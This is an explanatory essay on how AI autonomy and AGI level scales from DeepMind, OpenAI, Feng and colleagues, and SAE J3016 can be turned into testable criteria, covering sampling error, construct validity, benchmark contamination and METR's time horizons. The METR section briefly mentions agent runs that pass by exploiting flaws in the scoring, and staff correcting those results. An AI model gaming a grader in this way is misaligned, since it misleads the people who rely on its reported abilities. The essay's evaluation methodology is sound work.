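# Turning AI autonomy and AGI levels into tests and evidence

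## What the published level scales say and what they leave out

A level scale is an ordered list of stages that describes how capable, general or independent an artificial intelligence system is. The scales usually start with a simple tool or chatbot and end with a system that outperforms every human or works with nobody directing it. Google DeepMind published one in 2023, the press reported a five-stage scale from OpenAI in 2024, and three researchers at the University of Washington published another in 2025. Companies use these scales to describe their progress, and risk assessors use them to decide how much oversight a system needs.

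Some of the scales describe progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. People disagree about the exact meaning, and so about whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached it but left users to decide whether its new model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

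A placement is a claim that a system has reached a particular level on a scale. The published scales leave open most of what an outsider needs to know to check one: which tasks the system had to do, which people it had to match, what score counted as a pass, what conditions the test ran under, and who had the authority to rule on the result.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do at its best when tested. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, beats the world's top scientists at that task but can do no other, so it has high capability and almost no generality.

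Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing, approving or correcting it, and it can vary independently of the other two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a program that has only a calculator as a tool but runs all day in the background, doing sums without supervision. This program has high autonomy even though it can do very little. Autonomy would be low in a far more powerful program that had to consult its user before every action.

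Both of those programs are agents. Feng and colleagues define an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, such as a web browser or a computer's file system. The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, is called the scaffold (or harness). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole system, since that is what people use. The paper acknowledges that this has an awkward result, because the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness.

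A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Without a human baseline, readers can't tell whether a system that scores 70% on a benchmark is better or worse than a person.

### The driving levels

Much of the format comes from the car industry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). The level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and reacts to it, who takes over when something fails, and whether the feature works only in certain conditions, such as on motorways. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car does all the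 driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 feature handles its own failures without needing a person to take over, but works only in set conditions. A Level 5 feature has no such restriction.

People who write about AI wanted something like J3016's driving levels. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DeepMind's scale, credits the driving levels with making clear discussion of policy and progress possible. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, places J3016 in a longer line of scales that starts with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely and runs to DeepMind's.

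But scales that borrow from J3016 tend to leave out some of its features. The standard states explicitly that manufacturers assign the levels and that no complete set of tests could verify them. A level describes what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, so a feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle. The levels are not a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that the American guidance of September 2016 told manufacturers to determine their own level, and that the road safety regulator would review the choice and advise them if it disagreed.

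This works reasonably well for driving, which is one task with a familiar division of labour. A scale of general intelligence has to cover an open-ended set of tasks. Its levels are also claims about ability, which have to be tested by measurement because a declaration of design intent cannot settle them.

### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and then built a grid. The rows are levels of performance. Level 1, "Emerging", means "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". Level 2, "Competent", means "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults", and Level 3, "Expert", requires at least the 90th percentile. Level 4, called "Virtuoso" in early versions of the paper and "Exceptional" in later ones, requires at least the 99th. A Level 5 system outperforms all humans. The columns are "narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of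 tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. A chess engine can therefore be at Level 5 in the narrow column, while the chatbots of 2023 were at Level 1 in the general one.

Because it uses percentiles, the scale in "Levels of AGI" appears to be the most exact of the AI scales. A system must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks" to be a "Competent AGI", but the paper doesn't list these tasks. It explicitly leaves three questions for later work: which tasks make up the generality requirement, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

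"Levels of AGI" also leaves unsettled what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level. It first suggests that passing the majority of a future benchmark can be enough. A few lines later, it declines to give a percentage but expects it to be "very high", though probably short of 100%. A system that reached the required percentile on 60% of the tasks would be a Competent AGI on the first reading but fall well short on the second.

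The percentiles compare a system with "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, Morris and colleagues take that to mean adults who are literate and fluent in English, which is a large and varied group. For heart surgery or tax law, the skilled adults would presumably be a few thousand specialists, so reaching the 50th percentile would be much harder on some tasks than on others. A later paper by Burnell and colleagues, also from DeepMind and with three of the same authors, instead uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The median of that sample is likely to be far easier to beat on any specialised task.

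Most test conditions are also left open. Morris and colleagues think that whether the people in the comparison should have tools, including AI tools, may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they point out, the natural comparison is a driver who already has modern safety aids. They judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, but they also want tests that approximate performance in real use. These two standards can produce different ratings. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" in theory but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.

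"Levels of AGI" describes the kind of test that would be needed. Because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, the benchmark would have to be a "living" one, with a procedure for generating new tasks and agreeing on them. It might include open-ended, interactive tasks that people have to judge by hand. According to the paper, a tester can show that a system has not reached a level just by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it has reached the level is never quite final, though after enough new tasks the remaining failures may be too odd to matter. Any placement on a living benchmark therefore needs a date, which the paper does not mention, because next year's tasks may overturn it. The paper also does not specify who would agree on the new tasks, beyond a wish for many organisations and disciplines to take part.

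The benchmark did not follow quickly. As late as March 2026, Burnell and colleagues wrote that there was "no clear framework for measuring progress" toward AGI, and that existing efforts did not cover the breadth of human cognition or make robust comparisons with people.

DeepMind's paper puts autonomy on a separate scale, from "No AI" through "AI as a Tool" to "AI as an Agent". Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) said that DeepMind's levels made no reference to autonomy, which overlooks this second scale. In the paper, greater capability "unlocks" the higher autonomy levels but doesn't oblige anyone to use them, so a hospital could own a Level 3 system and let it act only on request.

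### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale is much shorter. The company showed it to employees in July 2024, and Axios gives the definitions from a document Bloomberg reproduced. The second stage, "Reasoners", is "human-level problem-solving". The third, "Agents", is "systems that can take actions". The fourth, "Innovators", is "AI that can aid in invention", and the fifth, "Organizations", is AI that can do the work of an organization.

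Read literally, some of these are very easy to satisfy. A spreadsheet can aid in invention, and a thermostat takes actions. The fuller Bloomberg report, which TechCentral republished, gives stricter definitions. A Reasoner does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools, an Agent can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf, and an Innovator comes up with innovations itself. These are better starting points for a test because they include a quantity, "several days", and the scale's only test condition, "without tools". But they do not specify which problems the Reasoner must solve, whether the doctorate must be in the relevant subject, or how often the Agent's several days of work must succeed.

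The ordering is also doubtful. The stages move from a style of interaction (conversation) to an ability, a degree of independence, a kind of output, and finally the scale of the work. A system might well help with an invention before anyone would trust it to work alone for several days, and the scale has no rule for placing such a system.

Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI drew up the list, and company leadership told staff that OpenAI was at the first stage and close to the second. They called the scale a work in progress and planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board. No outside party took part in the placement. None of the five definitions is labelled AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that one could find people who would call each of the five levels AGI, and that the hope was for "more specific grounding" than a yes-or-no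 question allows, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. But Axios suggested that "human-level problem solving" could prove as hard to specify as AGI itself, and that criticism seems right given the published wording.

### The user's role as a scale

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role rather than the agent's capability. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who is in charge at all times while the agent helps on demand. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, and both sides plan and carry out parts of the work. At Level 3 the user is a consultant, who supplies preferences and feedback while the agent "takes initiative in task planning and execution over extended time horizons". At Level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs consent for a consequential action. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can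 only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

To show that the developer chooses the level, they describe how one agent would behave at each of the five levels, given the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. Their scale is the most similar to the driving levels, since both divide work between a person and a machine. It also needs no comparison group, because no level requires the agent to outperform anyone. TrustX ARC traces the history of such scales and adopts this one to describe how independent an agent is.

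Feng and colleagues leave open which actions are consequential enough to need approval, though the line between an approver and an observer depends on it. They call the evaluation of autonomy an "important, yet still missing" piece, and sketch a procedure in which a user gives an agent more and more help until its success rate passes a threshold, T. They don't give T a value or specify a set of tasks. An agent that finishes 60% of its tasks alone would be at Level 5 if T were 50% but at some lower level if T were 90%. They propose that an outside body certify an agent's level.

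All of these scales use small numbers and everyday words, and they use them differently.

| Level | Driving (J3016) | DeepMind, performance | DeepMind, autonomy | OpenAI | Feng and colleagues, user's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No AI | No AI | none | none |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Emerging | AI as a tool | Chatbots | Operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Competent | AI as a consultant | Reasoners | Collaborator |
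| 3 | Conditional automation | Expert | AI as a collaborator | Agents | Consultant |
| 4 | High automation | Exceptional | AI as an expert | Innovators | Approver |
| 5 | Full automation | Superhuman | AI as an agent | Organizations | Observer |

"Consultant" is the easiest term to misread. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent definitions, reproduces both scales that use it. In DeepMind's scale the AI is the consultant and waits until a person calls on it, while in Feng and colleagues' scale the person is the consultant and the agent leads the work. A claim that a product "operates at consultant level" could mean either arrangement unless it names the scale.

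### What an assessor has to decide

The level descriptions don't give enough detail to place a real system. An evaluator first has to turn a level's description into a criterion, meaning a statement of tasks, conditions and results that is specific enough for a system to fail it.

The assessor must next choose what to measure. One option is the length of task a system can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need, and the assessor must then decide what success rate counts as being able to do the task. Another is the share of paid work the system can do, which suits OpenAI's charter definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A third is to test many separate abilities, which requires a rule for turning a mixture of high and low scores into one level. If the claim concerns autonomy, none of these measures is enough by itself, and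 the assessor must also examine how much the agent leaves to its user.

The assessor then has to set the test conditions: the scaffold, the tools, the time and money allowed, and the help given to the people in the comparison. Records of real use may support or contradict the test result, and the assessor has to decide how much weight to give them. Where a company has tied safety measures to a threshold, the assessor also needs a policy for unclear evidence, since wrongly clearing a dangerous model is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one. A model's level may differ between rival scales, so any report of it has to name the scale and its version. Someone must have the standing to announce the result, and whoever relies on it has to work out how much they can conclude from it.

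## Turning a level description into a claim that can fail

DeepMind's Level 2, "Competent", requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. If a company claimed this level for its model, almost no test result could refute the claim. If the model did badly at tax returns, the company could reply that it never counted tax returns among the tasks, that the accountants in the comparison were unusually good, or that the model would have passed with a better scaffold. Before the test, an assessor has to write a criterion that rules out such replies.

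### Writing the criterion

The assessor first specifies the exact version of the model, its scaffold, and how much time and money the system may spend on each task. Without a limit on time and money, a developer could run the model hundreds of times on one task and submit the best attempt.

The assessor next defines the population of tasks the claim covers and a method for sampling from it. Sampling from "cognitive tasks" requires someone to list them first. Morris and colleagues suggest including tasks that test whether a system can learn a new skill and whether it asks for help when it should. An assessor who collected only office work would probably miss both.

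The criterion must also specify who the people in the comparison are and how they work. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and systems the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, its score reflects how well it searches.

The success threshold sets how well the system must do to pass a single task, and a combining rule sets how many passes it needs to earn the level. Finally, the placement needs an expiry date, because developers update their systems and tests become outdated.

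Here is one way to write out "Competent". The figures are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

| Part of the criterion | "Competent", written out |
|---|---|
| System | One named model version in one named scaffold, with a limit of $50 per task |
| Tasks | A random sample of 200 from a public list of 5,000 non-physical tasks; the exact questions and files stay private |
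| Comparison group | Practitioner version: adults who regularly do the task. General-adult version: a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| Conditions | The same instructions, tools and eight-hour limit for people and system |
| Success threshold | A score at or above the comparison group's median |
| Combining rule | Passes on more than half of the full list, shown with 95% confidence |
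| Lapse date | Twelve months after the test, or earlier if the developer changes the model or scaffold |

Putting numbers on a level is only part of turning it into a claim that can fail. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numeric gates for its levels and requires assessors to publish one key threshold before the audit period, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results. At its Level 1, an agent must use at least three tools with at least 60% success "under mild shift". A system can clearly fail that requirement, but two testers could reach different results unless they used the same tasks and agreed on what counts as a mild shift.

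### Two versions of "Competent", two verdicts

Both comparison groups are defensible. The practitioner version follows the definition in DeepMind's paper, while the general-adult version uses the group that Burnell and colleagues later proposed. The general-adult version also has some support in DeepMind's paper, where Morris and colleagues say that "Competent" best matches older definitions of AGI, including one about the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

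Suppose an assessor tests one system against both groups. The system reaches the practitioners' median on 70 of the 200 tasks and the general adults' median on 150. It falls far short of "Competent" under the practitioner version but easily qualifies under the general-adult version. The 80 tasks that account for the difference would be ones like drafting a lease or reading an X-ray, which the system does better than most adults but worse than people who do them for a living. The two criteria are otherwise identical, so the different results come only from the choice of comparison group.

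It seems better to read "skilled adults" as practitioners of each task, and an employer would learn more from that comparison. Beating the median adult at reading X-rays shows very little, because most adults would be guessing. However, comparing systems with practitioners is expensive, since the assessor may have to recruit a different group for each of the 200 tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead compares systems with a "well-educated adult", who would presumably fall between practitioners and the median adult on most specialised tasks.

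*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) found a similar split between whole definitions of AGI. The paper takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks and checks it against five families of definition, plus a position under which there are no yes-or-no verdicts. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored all the definitions alone, so the exact tally deserves less weight than the disagreement between verdicts on overlapping evidence.

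### What 200 tasks can establish

Now suppose the developer improves the system, and the new version passes 112 of the 200 tasks against the practitioners, or 56%. That is more than half of the sample, but the claim is about all 5,000 tasks on the list, and a different random sample would have given a somewhat different score.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard way to calculate how much a pass rate would vary between samples of tasks. For tasks scored as pass or fail, the standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a pass rate of 56% on 200 tasks, that is √(0.56 × 0.44/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so it runs from about 49% to 63%.

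Because the interval includes values below 50%, the result does not establish that the system can pass more than half of the list. A system that could pass exactly half would still pass 112 or more of a random 200 about one time in 20. The result also does not show that the system falls short. The assessor withholds the level only because the criterion requires 95% confidence. Two more passes would have been just enough to meet it. The same 56% pass rate on a larger sample would also have met it. For example, 168 passes out of 300 give an interval of about 50.4% to 61.6%.

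The true uncertainty is often larger than this formula suggests. The formula assumes that the tester drew each task independently, which is untrue if the tasks come in related groups, such as 20 tasks from each of ten occupations. A system that is good at one bookkeeping task is probably good at the next, so the second task adds less information than an unrelated one would. When Miller calculated the effect for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the simple one. An error that large would widen the interval for 112 passes to roughly 35% to 77%. The human medians are also uncertain, particularly if only a dozen accountants attempted the tax return.

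Running the system several times on each task makes its score more precise, but the gain is limited. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty varies evenly from very easy to very hard, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third. More repeats can cut it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Five attempts at each of 200 tasks therefore give a less precise score than one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks.

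This arithmetic assumes that the tasks were drawn at random from the full list. If the developer or assessor picked them, the formula still gives 49% to 63%, but that interval is no longer a valid estimate for the full list. Someone who prefers tasks that a computer can score automatically will pick a lot of programming and mathematics, at which current models are unusually strong. A model that scores 56% on those tasks might score 35% on the full list. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

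A hand-picked set of questions can still show how a system does on that set. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the American standards agency, calls this "benchmark accuracy" and separates it from "generalized accuracy", which covers the wider population of similar questions. When the agency analysed 22 language models, it found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on a science test but not in generalized accuracy. Placing a system at a level is nearly always a claim about the wider population, so it should be reported with the interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider.

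### Whether the test measures the right thing

Random sampling lets evaluators use results on the 200 tasks to estimate performance on the full list of 5,000. It cannot show that the list fairly represents "cognitive tasks", or that a pass on the tax return reflects skill at tax. These are questions of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers measure traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly.

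In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with the problem. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what its makers claimed to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored them and what they concluded.

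Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% took all their material from datasets that happened to be available, another 27.0% did so in part, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. Only 32.4% included a comparison with people. The other two-thirds could not, as published, support a "Competent" rating, because that level is defined by a human percentile.

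These percentages are approximate. A second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, and agreement was moderate (an average of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, so it may not describe the tests behind a typical product launch.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers. Three correspond to parts of the criterion above: define the phenomenon, use a representative set of tasks, and report statistical uncertainty. The other five are to measure only that phenomenon, state the limits of any reused data, prepare for the possibility that models have already seen the answers, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid.

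Error analysis would be especially useful in the "Competent" example. The improved system failed 88 tasks, and an assessor who read the failed answers might find that 20 failed because they were in the wrong file format. The test would then partly measure how well the system follows formatting instructions. Whether those failures should count depends on the claim, but the assessor needs to know about them.

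In the same review, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. The step from "passes more than half of this list" to "is a Competent AGI" is much bigger, and the list's author has to argue for it.

### When the test becomes the target

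One objection to any fixed criterion is that developers will train for it. Once a company knows which test decides whether its model is "Competent", the model's score can rise without much improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen without cheating, because researchers who keep whichever methods do best on a popular benchmark will gradually end up with methods that suit that benchmark in particular.

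OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidates. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. The model's written reasoning for one of them included information about when the programmers had added a setting that the problem never mentioned.

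The test itself was also flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the full set. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a higher score may well reflect exposure to the answers.

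OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that the company withdrew this recommendation on 8 July 2026, after an audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

One reply to the objection is to keep the tasks private. Burnell and colleagues recommend this, and NIST (2026) has launched a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for mistakes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit that judged 15–24% of that benchmark's cases unsolvable. This audit was possible only because the tasks were public. Burnell and colleagues propose that an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results, which seems necessary for trusting a private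 test.

Another reply is to keep replacing the tasks. In the "Competent" example, the assessor can publish the list of 5,000 and still draw a new sample, with new questions and files, for each test. A developer training for the test would then have to improve the system across the whole list, which is what the criterion is supposed to reward. I think this answers much of the objection, provided the list is broad and the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

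An assessor can also require good results on several independent measures, on the theory that a developer cannot easily train for all of them. But tests with different names may not be independent. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as with one another. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject.

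Part of this overlap may be real, because a generally stronger model tends to do better at everything, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for that. Even so, adding a "reasoning" test to a "knowledge" test may provide very little extra evidence. A second test is more informative if it also differs in format and scoring.

None of these measures keeps a test good forever, so the criterion needs a lapse date. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after about 18 months, and its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than five months. The twelve months allowed in the example may already be too long for programming tasks.

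## Measuring a level by task length

Under the written-out criterion for "Competent", a five-minute lookup and an eight-hour report each count as one task. A scale can instead define its levels by how long the work takes. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that outperforms most experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t to finish the task.

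A 1-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects in images or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. At one minute, the tasks include looking up facts and answering questions about a short passage. At one hour, they include taking exams, diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions, and at one day they include negotiating business deals and reviewing scientific papers. A 1-month AGI would supervise large projects or found a startup. Ngo stops at one year because people can nearly always break a longer project into parts that don't require a view of the whole. The time limit applies only to the human experts, and Ngo deliberately leaves open how much computation the system may use.

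Ngo judged in 2023 that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from 1-hour AGIs. In the discussion below the post, he guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, which means doubling about every 5.4 months. He did not base either estimate on a test.

One commenter objected that an expert's second of thought may rest on years of preparation. The physicist Edward Witten, for example, could answer many questions about string theory instantly, but only because he had already thought about the subject for so long. The commenter also doubted that tasks of equal length are equally hard. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) might each take a month, but they expected AI to manage the first long before the second. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month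 tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. Checking that prediction requires tasks that people have timed and AI systems have attempted.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an AI evaluation research non-profit in Berkeley, California, used task length to measure AI systems' ability to do software work. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The article suggests this is because agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step.

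METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs to complete the task.

METR first hires people to do the tasks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. They may use the web but usually not AI assistants, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

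The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task is two hours long. A geometric mean suits these data because most of the times are fairly short and a few are much longer. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

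METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the model, and does six independent runs on each task in the main set. A program usually scores each run as a pass or a fail. Staff also look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those results.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

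P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P(success) is the predicted probability that one run succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the agent's 50% horizon, in the same units as t. The positive number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. "Exp" is the exponential function, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so each doubling of task length counts as an equal step. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half. Fitting the model means finding the b and h that best match the recorded passes and fails.

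Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 0.6. For a one-hour task, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. For an eight-hour task, the difference is 2 − 3 = −1, and the rate is 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), or 35%.

| Task length in human time | Predicted success, h = 4 hours and b = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
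| 40 hours | 12% |

The agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It completes just over three quarters of one-hour tasks and about one in eight of the tasks that take a person a full working week. The curve crosses 80% at about 48 minutes, so anyone who reports a horizon has to give the success rate with it.

The 50% could mean that the agent has an even chance on every four-hour task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the others. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, was somewhere in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The six runs on a task therefore tend to have the same result. In a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated that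 if task length alone set the odds and each run were independent, all six runs would succeed or all six would fail on about 60% of tasks, but this happened on 83%.

### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour task might take an agent an hour. The calculator program that Feng and colleagues imagined, which does sums in the background all day, can run for as long as it is left on but would have a very short horizon.

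A developer also can't reach a long horizon by combining many short tasks. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR wants tasks that are hard to split up, and gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day, or any particular share of jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields, not from a sample of paid work. They have clear goals and results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The task lengths also assume a worker who is new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in that time.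 Someone who knew the code well might need far less. This is a version of the Witten objection that the measured time leaves out the expert's preparation.

### From two seconds to a working week

The 2025 study tested twelve models released since 2019. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog summary, reports that the study found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the horizon doubling about every seven months.

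In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, fixed or dropped confusing ones, and re-tested 14 models. Most estimates stayed within their earlier ranges, but the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

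METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revised suite shows a slightly different trend. It admits it had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks. An assessor who uses the horizon as a criterion would need such a rule, for the same reason that the 200 tasks in the "Competent" example must be a random sample from a public list.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
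|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

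The intervals get wider towards the bottom of the table because the suite has few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the Opus 4.6 figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but does not take it literally, because the benchmark was almost saturated. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls, and the results fit a horizon of 12 hours about as well as one of 40. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

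METR updated its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

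At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original study's seven-month doubling time. But Time Horizon 1.1 gives recent doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, and 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between the two. The November figure therefore looks like a continuation of the recent trend rather than a new acceleration.

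In the same update, models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which presumably takes a person much less than a week. A model can thus have a week-long horizon on work that a program can check and still do poorly on a much shorter task that needs judgment.

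### Whether longer tasks are really harder

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend but never fall.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

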